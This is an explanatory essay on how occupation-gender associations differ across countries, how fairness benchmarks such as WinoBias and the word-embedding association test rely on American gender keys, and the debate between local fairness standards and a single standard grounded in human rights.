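# Occupation-gender associations across world regions and the case for and against a single fairness standard

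## What occupation-gender associations are and how fairness tests use them

An occupation-gender association is a link between a job and women or men, either in people's minds or in the texts they write. These associations can differ between countries. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-country survey in which respondents in the United States strongly associated "secretary" with women, while respondents in India associated it with men.

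This matters for testing large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and other AI that handles text about people. Researchers who test whether such a system treats women and men fairly often need a list of which jobs count as women's and which as men's, and several widely used tests take that list from United States labour statistics. When used on a system built for India, these tests count "secretary" as a woman's job, the opposite of what the Indian respondents reported. A better list might fix that, but it is harder to say whether countries with different associations should also have different standards of fairness.

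### Four meanings of "a woman's job"

Someone who calls secretary "a woman's job" may simply mean that most secretaries are women. The female share of an occupation is the percentage of its workers who are women, as recorded in labour statistics. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used American figures in which women made up 95% of secretaries, 90% of nurses and 2% of carpenters. Occupational segregation is the uneven spread of women and men across occupations.

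The speaker may instead be reporting a possibly mistaken belief about the numbers. The perceived share is the percentage of an occupation's workers that people believe are women. Kazemi and colleagues measured this roughly by asking who "most often" does each job and offering five answers, from "almost always done by men" to "almost always done by women".

A stereotype about traits is also different, because people may think that secretaries and women are both obliging without having any view on how many secretaries are women.

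Finally, the speaker may mean that the job is proper for women and improper for men. When people share such a view, it is an occupational gender norm. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) mentions a broader norm: the consensus was once that women should not have careers, but most Americans, though by no means all, now think a career is as appropriate for a woman as for a man.

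One person can hold any combination of these. An American may know that nearly all secretaries are women and still think the job is suitable for her son. The survey answers about secretaries are about what share of them people think are women, so they are not evidence that Indians consider secretarial work improper for women.

### The word-embedding association test

Computer scientists were measuring such links in text well before chatbots were common. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (typically about 300) computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

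Caliskan-Islam and colleagues modelled their word-embedding association test on the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment that times people as they sort words into paired categories. People who sort faster when "female" shares a key with "family" presumably link the two. The embedding version replaces reaction time with cosine. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (two groups of jobs, say), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (male words and female words). The association of a single word w is its average cosine with the male words minus its average cosine with the female words:

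$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size then compares the two groups of jobs:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(w,A,B) \text{ over all words in } X \text{ and } Y}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose X contains "engineer" and "lawyer", and Y contains "nurse" and "clerk". If "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.22 with the female words, its association is 0.08. Suppose the associations are 0.02 for "lawyer", −0.06 for "nurse" and 0.00 for "clerk". The X words average 0.05 and the Y words −0.03, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of the four values, which measures how widely they scatter, is 0.05, so the score is d = 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6. The maximum score is 2.0, and a negative score would mean that the Y words lean more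 towards the male words than the X words do.

In a very large collection of web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for the association of male names with career words and female names with family words. Using a related measure for single words, they also found that the gender associations of 50 occupation words closely followed the share of women in those occupations in the United States. They suspected that their web text was disproportionately American.

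A high effect size shows that the two groups separate cleanly, but the gap between them may be tiny. Because the formula divides by the scatter, shrinking all four associations in the example to a tenth of their size leaves d at exactly 1.6. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) describes another flaw, which is that with one target word on each side, the score is always +2 or −2 unless the two words tie. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) explains that the test can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that there is none.

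### WinoBias and Winogender

In 2018 two teams independently published tests of coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun such as "she" refers to. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The overwhelmed person is the physician, whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". A system that gets the sentence right with "he" and wrong with "she" is relying on gender.

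Zhao and colleagues wrote 3,160 sentences of this general kind, covering 40 occupations, and called the set WinoBias. They split the occupations by female share in the American figures. Physicians were 38% female, so linking "he" to the physician is "pro-stereotypical" and linking "she" is "anti-stereotypical". A system passes if it is equally accurate on both types. All three systems they tested failed, with an average gap of 21.1 points on F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 100. When the grammar didn't help show whom the pronoun referred to, the best published system at the time scored 76.0 on the pro-stereotypical sentences and 49.4 on the anti-stereotypical ones.

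A fairness test's gender key is the list that sorts occupations into female-typed and male-typed. The WinoBias key uses a cutoff of 50% female, so "salesperson", at 48%, counts as male-typed and "editor", at 52%, counts as female-typed.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other test, Winogender. It has 720 sentences about 60 occupations, again with gender percentages from US labour statistics. In one example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she", "he" or "they" knew it was too late, and only the pronoun changes between versions. A test that changes only a person's gender and checks that the system's decision stays the same is called an invariance test. A rule-based system gave different answers for the male and female versions in 68% of the pairs, a statistical system in 28% and a neural one in 13%. Rudinger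 and colleagues wrote that Winogender can reveal bias but cannot rule it out, which is also true of the embedding test.

If a tester in India moved "secretary" to the male side of the WinoBias key, the sentence about the physician would contain two male-typed jobs instead of one male-typed and one female-typed. A system that always picked the right person would pass under either key, but for other systems the key determines which mistakes count as stereotyped. If a system trained on Indian text tended to treat secretaries as male, the resulting errors would count as anti-stereotyped under the American key and partly cancel the system's stereotyped errors on other jobs.

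Some researchers now label occupations as male-typed or female-typed for a particular region. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) does this for India, labeling auto-rickshaw driver and pandit (a Hindu priest) as male-typed and beautician as female-typed. It also labels "chef" as female-typed, whereas WinoBias labels "cook" as male-typed.

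### What testers use in 2026

Pronoun puzzles are a poor guide to how a model writes whole stories, and newer tests measure what the model writes. Chen and colleagues built OccuGender, which has 50 prompt templates. Some ask for the gender of a person in a given job. Others have the model continue a remark about such a person, and the test records how probable "he", "she" and "they" are. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had an openly documented model write 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, at four stages of its training. Half the prompts stated the worker's gender and half left it to the model. When the choice was left to the model, it made workers female more often than they are in the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Kazemi and colleagues asked models for film,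 video and podcast scripts, partly because earlier work had found that multiple-choice tests predict long-form writing poorly.

The format of these tests has changed more than the data used for comparison. OccuGender takes its 40 jobs from 2021 US labour data, and Gadhia and colleagues compare their narratives with the 2025 figures, which they treat as a reference point but not as a target for models to match. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models. Researchers adapted an existing test in 35 of the papers, built their own in 45, and combined the two approaches in 26.

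### Standard, benchmark and harm

A fairness standard is a principle for deciding what treatment or portrayal counts as fair. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to measure whether a system meets a standard. WinoBias rests on something like the principle that a worker's gender should not affect how well a system understands a sentence about them. The benchmark consists of 3,160 sentences and the rule of equal accuracy, and the gender key is one component of it. Testers can replace the key without changing the principle. They can also publish a benchmark without committing to a standard. Chen and colleagues, for example, deliberately do not define how an ideal model would behave on OccuGender.

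In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language systems. They argued that calling a system biased always involves a judgement about what is harmful, to whom and why, and that many of the papers never stated this judgement. They sorted the harms into two main kinds. An allocative harm (they write "allocational") arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A hiring tool that marks women down for secretarial posts causes allocative harm, and a story generator that never portrays a secretary as a woman may cause representational harm.

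Thirty of the 146 papers gave allocative harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. WinoBias measures a gap in accuracy, not either kind of harm directly. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) puts such gaps under a separate heading, capability fairness, on the expectation that they lead to harm later.

### What it means for associations to "transfer"

A test written for one country is safe to use in another if the associations carry over, which can mean three things. The occupations may keep the same order, from most female to most male. Each association may keep the same strength, so that a job that is overwhelmingly female in one country is overwhelmingly female in the other. Or each may keep the same direction, so that no job is mostly female in one country and mostly male in the other. A change in direction, as with "secretary" between the United States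 and India, is called a reversal.

Studies usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two lists of figures rise and fall together. At +1 they move in perfect step, at 0 there is no such pattern, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. The ordinary correlation (Pearson's r) uses the figures themselves, while a rank correlation uses only their order. Neither changes if every figure in one list drops by 20 points, because correlations don't measure the overall level of the figures.

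Five invented occupations show what this can hide:

| Occupation | Female share, country 1 | Female share, country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 30% |
| D | 30% | 15% |
| E | 10% | 5% |

The jobs are in the same order in both countries, so the rank correlation is 1.0, and Pearson's r is 0.98. Yet jobs B and C employ mostly women in country 1 and mostly men in country 2, so a gender key made in country 1 would be wrong about two of the five jobs in country 2.

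In real data, too, two measures can be correlated but differ widely in level. Rudinger and colleagues compared American labour statistics with the gender of occupation words in a large body of web news and found a correlation of 0.67, yet "manager" was 38.5% female in the statistics and about 5% female in the text. Correlations from small samples can also arise by chance. Across 12 occupations, the survey answers that Kazemi and colleagues collected correlated with official female shares at 0.95 in the United States and 0.42 in India. With so few occupations, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.42 would occur about 18% of the time if there were no link.

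Some associations also keep the same direction across regions while others reverse. Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, ran the embedding test on English web pages from five world regions. Male names went with career and female names with family in all five, with scores from 1.508 in Asia to 1.885 in North America. For science against arts, the score was 1.247 in Africa and −0.655 in Europe, where the science words leaned towards women. The change of sign is more informative than the size of the scores, because effect size is a poor measure of an association's strength.

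An answer key that labels each occupation as either male or female, as WinoBias's does, depends only on the direction of each association. It can remain correct across countries where the strength of those associations differs greatly, but a high correlation between countries does not guarantee that it is correct in each of them.

### Three positions

Even with good local data, a tester must decide what a model's output should match. The tester could use a local baseline, which is a country's own statistics or survey answers, or a parity target, which calls for portraying women and men equally often in an occupation. Kazemi and colleagues see a problem with both. A model tuned to the local survey reproduces patterns that the population may be trying to change, and one tuned to an even balance imposes its developers' values.

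Survey data alone cannot settle that choice. Surveys of norms can support descriptive relativism, the factual claim that moral beliefs differ between societies, but they cannot establish metaethical relativism, the claim that moral judgements are true only relative to a society or framework.

There are three competing positions on fairness standards. Supporters of local standards think each society's own associations and values should determine what counts as fair treatment or portrayal there. Supporters of a single standard grounded in human rights think women and men have the same claim to equal treatment whatever the local custom. A third group would apply one principle of fairness everywhere but use each country's own jobs, statistics and stereotypes to judge whether a system meets it.

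## The case that one benchmark misrepresents other regions

Arguments for local standards usually start with where existing tests come from. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, looked at the 138 papers that a leading conference on fairness in computing published in 2019 and 2020. Only a handful mentioned a non-Western country, and only one discussed such a country in any depth.

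Critics make three complaints about using Western tests everywhere. The tests' labels for which jobs are associated with men or women may be wrong for some countries. The items may leave out jobs and themes that matter locally. The categories may also leave out whole divisions of society, such as caste, and changing the list of jobs would not add them.

### What American law and data take for granted

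Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, most of them in India, who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. They also read news reports and policy documents about AI systems used there. They argue that the usual fairness methods depend on American conditions that India lacks.

Early research on fair algorithms largely concerned American policing, housing, loans and education. Researchers borrowed terms such as "disparate impact" and "equal opportunity" from American law and looked for statistical measures to match. These measures don't account for India's own legal remedies for discrimination, which include quotas.

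Other conditions concern data. Statistical tests of fairness assume that each record corresponds to one person. Interviewees said this assumption often fails in India, where many women borrow phones. Some described surveys in which the male head of a household answered for the women and the interviewer recorded his answers as theirs. About half the population had no internet access at the time, and most of those people were women, rural residents or Adivasis (members of indigenous tribes).

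American campaigners against facial recognition also had public datasets, an active press and companies that responded to complaints, and they won bans and moratoria. The interviewees described little of this in India, so a bad benchmark score may have less effect there.

The evidence is qualitative. Interviews with experts, some of whom the team found through personal contacts, can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. Sambasivan and colleagues note that gender gaps in the Indian workforce follow very different patterns from those in the West, but they give no figures by occupation. The problem with household surveys also affects any Indian benchmark built to replace an American one, because a survey of Indian women's views partly records men's views if husbands answer for their wives.

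### When the gender key is wrong

The complaint about gender keys is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a test covers ten occupations, and on each of them a model is 20 points more accurate when the pronoun fits the local association. The test's American key agrees with local associations on eight of the jobs and has the opposite direction for the other two, as it would for "secretary" in India. The benchmark then records a stereotyped bias of 20 points on eight jobs and an anti-stereotyped bias of 20 points on two:

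$$\frac{8\times 20+2\times(-20)}{10}=12$$

Gender changes the model's accuracy by 20 points on every job, but the reported average is 12. If the bias has the same size *b* on every job and the key is wrong for a fraction *r* of them, the reported average is *b*(1 − 2*r*). If the key were wrong for half the jobs, this model's average would be zero.

The error can also rank models incorrectly. If a second model followed American associations by 20 points on all ten jobs, it would score the full 20. A developer in India who relied on the benchmark would then choose the first model as fairer, although gender affects the accuracy of both by the same amount.

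Switching to a correct Indian key would shift the error to the second model. The first model would now score 20 and the second 12, because the second model's American stereotypes would count as anti-stereotyped on two of the jobs. A local key gives the right total only for a model that follows local associations, because positive and negative numbers cancel when a tester averages them.

*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) uses a score that avoids the cancelling. Each model answers each item ten times, choosing between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped alternative. An even split scores 0 and ten identical choices score 1. Swapping the two labels does not change the score, so it does not distinguish a model that follows stereotypes from one that reverses them. A model that chose at random would average about 0.25 rather than 0.

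One published test, which used names instead of jobs, ranked two language models differently for gender bias depending on whether the names were American or Indian. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) compared mBERT, a general multilingual model, with MuRIL, which has the same design but learned from more Indian text. They put men's and women's names into template sentences, had each model fill in a blank, and counted the words that appeared significantly more often with one gender. With 300 American names, such as Mary and John, MuRIL appeared less biased than mBERT. That result did not hold with 300 Indian names, such as Pooja and Rahul. MuRIL recognised Indian names better and had also learned more stereotyped associations with them.

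None of this counts against the principle behind WinoBias, that gender should make no difference to accuracy. The score of 12 is wrong only because the correct score under that principle is 20. A faulty key causes a measurement error, and people who want one fairness standard for every country have as much reason to correct it as people who want different standards for different countries.

### When jobs and themes are missing

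Correcting the WinoBias key for India would still leave the same 40 occupations, which include "sheriff" but not "auto-rickshaw driver" or "pandit". Gamboa and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem in some English tests, which mention rugby or a "star quarterback". Researchers adapting these tests have replaced the sport with one played locally, such as basketball, or deleted the item.

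Borah and colleagues tried to find locally gendered themes from scratch. They used a collection of English web pages sorted by country domain, so a page on a .in domain counts as Indian. For each of five regions, they took the three countries with the most pages and drew 94,000 examples from each country.

They kept only the examples containing a gendered word, drawn from 52 pairs such as "brother" and "sister", and divided them into a female set and a male set. A topic-modelling program, which groups texts that use similar words, found the recurring themes, and a language model named them. They classed each theme as female or male by comparing how strongly, on average, its texts from each set fitted it.

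They then paired the themes, because the word-embedding association test compares two groups of words. They matched a female theme with a male one if the female theme's cosine similarity to "she" was within 0.01 of the male theme's cosine similarity to "he", or if the same held with the pronouns swapped. To use invented numbers, a female theme with a similarity of 0.312 to "she" could be paired with a male theme with a similarity of 0.318 to "he". The pairs included "marriage" with "Bollywood actors and films" for Asia, and "education" with "music" for Europe.

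Participants then took a timed test, a version of the Implicit Association Test that used faces and the new themes. Those who responded more slowly when the female theme shared a key with male faces presumably linked each theme with the gender that the web text suggested. In every region tested, at least one of the new pairs produced a larger delay than the standard pair, career and family.

Finally, they ran the embedding test itself. They applied the new pairs to Reddit posts and United Nations speeches, and the three standard gender tests to the web text of each region. In the standard tests, a positive score means that the first theme leans towards men and the second towards women:

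| Region | Countries | Career–family | Maths–arts | Science–arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nigeria, Mali, Gabon | 1.798 | 1.429 | 1.247 |
| Asia | India, Singapore, Philippines | 1.508 | 1.187 | 0.330 |
| Europe | Ireland, United Kingdom, Spain | 1.610 | 0.334 | −0.655 |
| North America | Canada, United States, Bermuda | 1.885 | 0.703 | 0.036 |
| Oceania | New Zealand, Palau, Vanuatu | 1.727 | 1.158 | 0.725 |

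The career–family column weakens the critics' case, because the most familiar Western test carries over to every region. Their case looks much stronger in the science–arts column, where the association reverses in Europe.

But the science–arts figures may not reflect regional culture. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a score of 1.24 on the same test using a far larger web collection, which they suspected was disproportionately American. The North American text here scores 0.036. These two collections should resemble each other, yet their scores differ by more than those of North America and Europe. The choice of text and embedding method may therefore matter as much as the region.

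The published p-values don't help interpret the scores. A p-value in this test is normally the probability that a random regrouping of the words would score at least as high, so a score near zero should have a large p-value. But for North America, Borah and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00001 for the score of 0.036 and 0.04 for the score of 1.885.

The text may also come from writers outside the region, since a web domain shows where someone registered a site, which may not be where the writer lives. Two of the three African countries, Mali and Gabon, have long used French as the language of government and schooling, so it is unclear who wrote the English pages under their domains. Borah and colleagues give "fashion and lifestyle" as an example of an association that changes with region, because they found it was a male theme in Africa but a female one in Europe and North America. But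 the most common phrases in the African theme include "air max", "tods outlet" and "pas cher" (French for "cheap"), which look like advertising for discount shoes.

Other themes have names that don't fit their contents. The main words in a male North American theme called "reproductive health" are "download", "available", "pdf", "online" and "edition". Participants in the timed test saw only the theme names, so their reactions cannot confirm that the web text had this association. "Reproductive health" and "fashion and style" were one of the pairs that produced a longer delay than career and family, but this may be only because participants linked fashion with women.

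The pairing rule causes some of the oddities. Career and family make a natural contrast because people often have to choose between them. But the rule matches themes solely by whether they lean equally far in opposite directions, so it also pairs "kids' furniture and decor" with "building and designing boats". The method for labelling themes also ignores how many texts came from each set. A theme could be labelled female even if most of its texts came from the male set, provided the few from the female set fitted it more closely.

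In the human check, three women and three men represented each region except Oceania, which had no participants. All of them were students or staff on a college campus. Samples this small can show that a theme is worth investigating, but they cannot establish what people across a continent believe.

The study offers little direct evidence about occupations, because its pairs are themes such as marriage and football. In a side experiment, Borah and colleagues looked for the words closest to "she" and "he" in each region's text, and "secretary" was among those closest to "she" in Asia. But the Indian respondents in the survey by Kazemi and colleagues associated that job with men. Combining text from India, Singapore and the Philippines may hide the kind of national difference that the critics want a benchmark to detect.

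The study supports the general complaint that a fixed list of Western themes can miss local ones, such as Bollywood, which a translated American word list would not include. It is much weaker evidence about which themes each region links with women or men.

### Tests that local people write

Asking people who know a region is a more direct way to find its stereotypes. For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 native or fluent speakers of 16 languages. The contributors listed all the stereotypes they could think of from places where they had lived and spoken the language. They translated each stereotype into English, then from English into the other languages, and marked whether people in the regions they knew would recognise it.

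The result was 304 stereotypes with labels for 37 regions. The contributors also wrote 443 contrasting statements, such as "girls like blue" to pair with "boys like blue". A tester can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions, using only stereotypes that local people recognise. This addresses the wrong-key problem much more directly than translation does, because each statement is labelled with the regions where it applies.

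Stereotypes collected from local contributors are not always specific to their region. "Kids are pure at heart", for example, entered the collection in Hindi, but contributors recognised it in more than 30 regions. Mitchell and colleagues found that gender stereotypes were by far the most commonly shared across regions. They counted 1,129 that people in at least two regions recognised, compared with 267 about people from particular regions and 82 about occupational groups. The collection contains only 304 stereotypes, so these counts must use a smaller unit, and gender was also its most common subject. The counts therefore don't prove that a given gender stereotype is more widely recognised than one about, say, age. They do suggest that the critics' complaint is weaker for gender in general than for some other subjects, though this may not hold for particular jobs.

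Each language in SHADES had at least two contributors, which is few for a language like Arabic, which is spoken in more than a dozen of the listed regions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed stereotypes from minorities within a region and name sub-Saharan Africa as a gap.

Reusing a dataset can further reduce the amount of local material. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) applies a new test to SHADES. The test requires sentences in which the group comes before the description and the description doesn't change with the group. Of the 304 stereotypes, 194 met these conditions in English, 186 in Russian, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese.

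A benchmark with local input at one stage may also lack it at the next. *StereoTales* (2026) has models write stories in ten languages, using prompts that its team translated by hand and adapted to each culture, but the human ratings of the resulting associations come from 247 annotators in the United Kingdom.

Gamboa and colleagues examined 124 multilingual and non-English benchmarks. For 45 of them, the developers explicitly explained how they had handled cultural differences. For another 65, the developers had involved local people but didn't record what those people changed or why. The remaining 14 showed no attention to culture. Five of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, including Hausa and Javanese, had no bias test.

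Even a test in the right language may suit only some of the countries where it is spoken. Sun collected 12,000 Reddit posts and translated only the search terms, so the posts kept their original wording. Residents of each country checked the English and Spanish items. Across six models, the average gender score was 0.200 for posts from Canadian forums and 0.294 for Australian ones, and 0.301 for Spain and 0.319 for Mexico. The sets of posts covered different topics, and Sun warns against attributing the differences to nationality. The models were several generations old when the study appeared. Still, a single score for English would have hidden the gap between Canada and Australia.

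### When a whole division is missing

The categories in SHADES include gender, age, nationality, ethnicity, disability and social class. They do not include caste or religion, although SHADES covers Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

Sambasivan and colleagues tabulate the social divisions along which AI could treat Indians unfairly. Their table starts with caste, an inherited, ranked social identity, and also covers gender, religion, disability, class, ethnicity, and gender identity and sexual orientation. Dalits, ranked lowest in the caste hierarchy, make up about 17% of India's population.

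Jobs can reveal caste, and Sambasivan and colleagues give the example of manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand. A hiring tool that marks down everyone who has done this work could treat women and men identically, and so pass an invariance test for gender, while still disadvantaging Dalit applicants.

Bhatt and colleagues swapped caste terms in 1,050 sentences from Indian news and magazine articles. A widely used program for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative gave lower scores when the term was "Dalit" or "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged groups). They also found job stereotypes unrelated to gender. All six of their Indian annotators said society widely associates Tamils with being mathematicians, and four said it widely associates Biharis, who come from one of India's poorer states, with labouring.

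Local annotators often disagreed, however. The team had paired regional identities with jobs, traits and habits, and at least three annotators recognised a stereotype in only 15 of the 2,556 pairs. The team also tried to collect stereotypes about caste and gender identity but got no reliable results, possibly because the annotators, though Indian, didn't know enough about the lives of the people concerned, such as Dalits.

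A missing category makes a benchmark incomplete, but it does not make the gender results wrong. The usual remedy is to add the category, and Gamboa and colleagues found several teams that had done this for caste, disease or family structure. Teams in Sweden and South Korea instead merged race with ethnicity and nationality because they considered the American category of race a poor fit.

Quotas raise a harder problem because the fairness standard itself is in dispute. India's constitution provides for "reservations", which set aside places in education and government for Dalits, Adivasis and other disadvantaged groups. If a tester changed only an applicant's caste and required the same admission decision, a system that correctly applied the quota would fail the test. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fairness measures for India should conform to reservations, and that importing Western ideas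 of fairness risks "value imposition". Supporters of a human-rights standard can reply that quotas are a means to equality rather than an exception to it.

This appeal to Indian values does not support matching a model to popular beliefs about women's work, whichever side is right about quotas. The quotas exist to undo an old hierarchy, and many people's associations between caste and occupation are part of it. Someone who defends quotas on these grounds has little reason to defer to a survey in which most respondents think a job belongs to men.

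Sambasivan and colleagues also warn that localising a model's fairness and changing nothing else can be "window dressing". For example, police in eight Indian states used a Western facial recognition system that its supplier had retrained on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce bias, but these stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied. Sambasivan and colleagues ultimately want global approaches that can reflect the needs of different places, with room for some principles that apply only in one context.

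## The case for one standard grounded in human rights

Suppose an Indian company uses an AI tool to shortlist applicants for a secretarial job, and the tool ranks a man above an equally qualified woman because it has learned to associate secretaries with men. Supporters of a human-rights standard think the company has wronged her, even if a survey shows that many Indians share the association. They would say the same of a man in the United States who was ranked lower because the tool favoured women.

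Supporters of this position can accept that countries differ. Women may hold 90% of the positions in an occupation in one country and 20% in another, and people in both countries may know this, without anyone having done wrong. But supporters deny that such facts justify unequal treatment of a person who wants the job. A gender norm about an occupation doesn't justify unequal treatment just because it is popular, since the people it excludes have a claim against the people who share it.

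### What the texts require, and of whom

The legal side of the argument rests mainly on four international documents. The oldest is the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948. Article 23 gives everyone the right to work and to "free choice of employment". The negotiators regarded free choice of profession as part of the article's core, according to Utrecht University's *Article 23*. Article 2 bars distinctions based on sex, among other grounds, in all the declaration's rights. The preamble calls on "every organ of society" to promote these rights, a phrase broad enough to include a software company. But the declaration is not a treaty, and a rejected applicant could not sue anyone under it.

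The United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women* (CEDAW, 1979) is a treaty binding on the states that ratify it. Article 1 defines discrimination against women as any distinction, exclusion or restriction based on sex whose purpose or effect is to impair women's equal enjoyment of their rights. Under Article 11, states must take "all appropriate measures" to give women free choice of profession and the same job opportunities as men, including the same selection criteria. Article 2(e) extends this duty to discrimination by "any person, organization or enterprise". A state may therefore break the treaty if it does nothing about companies' biased hiring tools, though the companies do not, because the treaty binds only states.

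Article 5(a) requires states to work to change cultural patterns of conduct, so as to eliminate prejudices and practices based on the superiority of one sex or on "stereotyped roles for men and women". Article 10(c) sets a similar aim for education and names textbook revision as one way to pursue it. If a treaty obliges a country to change some of its gender associations, those associations are an odd choice as the country's measure of fairness. But Article 5(a) does not cover every occupation-gender association. It targets the belief that carpentry is a man's role, not accurate knowledge that most carpenters are men.

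CEDAW also permits some unequal treatment. Article 4(1) lets a state adopt temporary measures to speed up equality in practice, such as reserving training places for women, but the state must end them once women have equal opportunity and treatment. A system that correctly applied such a measure would fail an invariance test, just as one that applied India's caste quotas would. According to a United Nations fact sheet on the treaty, a state cannot comply merely by passing gender-neutral laws.

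The International Labour Organisation's *Discrimination (Employment and Occupation) Convention* (1958, ILO Convention 111) protects men as well as women. It covers any distinction, exclusion or preference based on sex that impairs equality of opportunity or treatment in employment, including access to training and to particular occupations. Article 1(2) makes an exception for the "inherent requirements" of a job. A director casting the part of a queen might rely on this exception, but an employer whose only reason is that secretaries are usually men could not. All states that ratify the convention must promote equality, but they may do so "by methods appropriate to national conditions and practice".

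Only the fourth document, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is about AI. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Compliance is voluntary. Most of the provisions concern what governments should do, but the document also offers ethical guidance to companies, researchers and users. Paragraph 66 asks governments to make these groups disclose and combat "any kind of stereotyping" in the output of AI systems.

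The UNESCO recommendation also affirms cultural diversity but gives human rights precedence over it. Under paragraph 65, governments should take local customs and religious traditions fully into account, but "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Paragraph 14 lets individuals and groups define "quality of life" for themselves as long as their definition does not violate anyone's rights.

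India has ratified both CEDAW and the ILO convention, while the United States has ratified neither, so a standard based on these treaties is hard to describe as an American one imposed on everyone else. A tester who applies the treaties in India holds the country to commitments its own government made, which is not true of a tester who uses a gender key made from American labour statistics.

### Human rights as a common basis for AI

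Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, agree with supporters of local standards that Western values spread with AI systems without debate, but their remedy is for developers to state which values they are using. They think human rights are an especially promising choice because people in many cultures already accept them. They cite support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and point out that movements from indigenous peoples' campaigns to the Arab Spring have claimed these rights for themselves.

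They also think rights can correct American fairness research's narrow focus on race and gender. The Universal Declaration gives religion and language the same standing, and it also lists "social origin" and "birth", which seem to cover caste. Where a country's own laws fail to protect some group, critics can check those laws against a universal list.

The approach also helps to assign responsibility, which a bias score doesn't do. In the shortlisting example, the applicant has the right to equal access to work, and the state has a duty to protect it. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), the company has its own responsibility to find and prevent harm to people's rights. But AI researchers had made little use of the approach when Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed it. Among 138 papers and abstracts from a leading fairness conference, they found one research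 paper and two tutorials that engaged with human-rights scholarship.

Prabhakaran and colleagues answer four objections. They largely concede the first two, that the language of rights neglects collective goods and the distribution of wealth, and that it neglects non-human life. They reply that rights are only a minimum, and that respecting them is necessary for a system to be ethical but not sufficient. The other two objections would undermine even a minimum. One is that moral norms vary so much that one society may properly allow what another calls a violation, and the other is that human rights are Western and spreading them continues colonialism.

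Their reply about variation draws on *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007), by the political scientist Jack Donnelly. In his view, human rights are universal for the modern world but not timeless. He thinks some past societies, including premodern Europe, did not recognise them. He argues that modern states and markets now threaten people everywhere in similar ways, that rights are the best protection anyone has found, and that nearly all governments and many moral traditions have come to endorse them.

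Donnelly thinks the broad concept of each right is universal, but that societies can reasonably differ in how they interpret it and how they put each interpretation into practice. Two countries might disagree about whether free choice of profession includes a right to public childcare, and one might enforce equal hiring through its courts while the other relies on labour inspectors. But a rule that women may not be mechanics denies the right instead of interpreting it.

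The weak point in this defence is that it relies on agreement. Broad support for human rights does not show that they are right, just as a survey in which most people think a job improper for women does not show that those people are right. Agreement does make the standard less of an imposition, but supporters also need a moral argument if they want to say that a dissenting society is mistaken.

### The 1947 statement and the charge of Western origin

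The best-known early protest came in 1947, before the Universal Declaration was finished. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent the UN drafting commission a *Statement on Human Rights*, written largely by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits. The board argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. It also argued that science had found no way to rank cultures, and that standards are relative to the culture that produces them. It concluded that a declaration based on the values of Western Europe and America would not apply to humanity as a whole.

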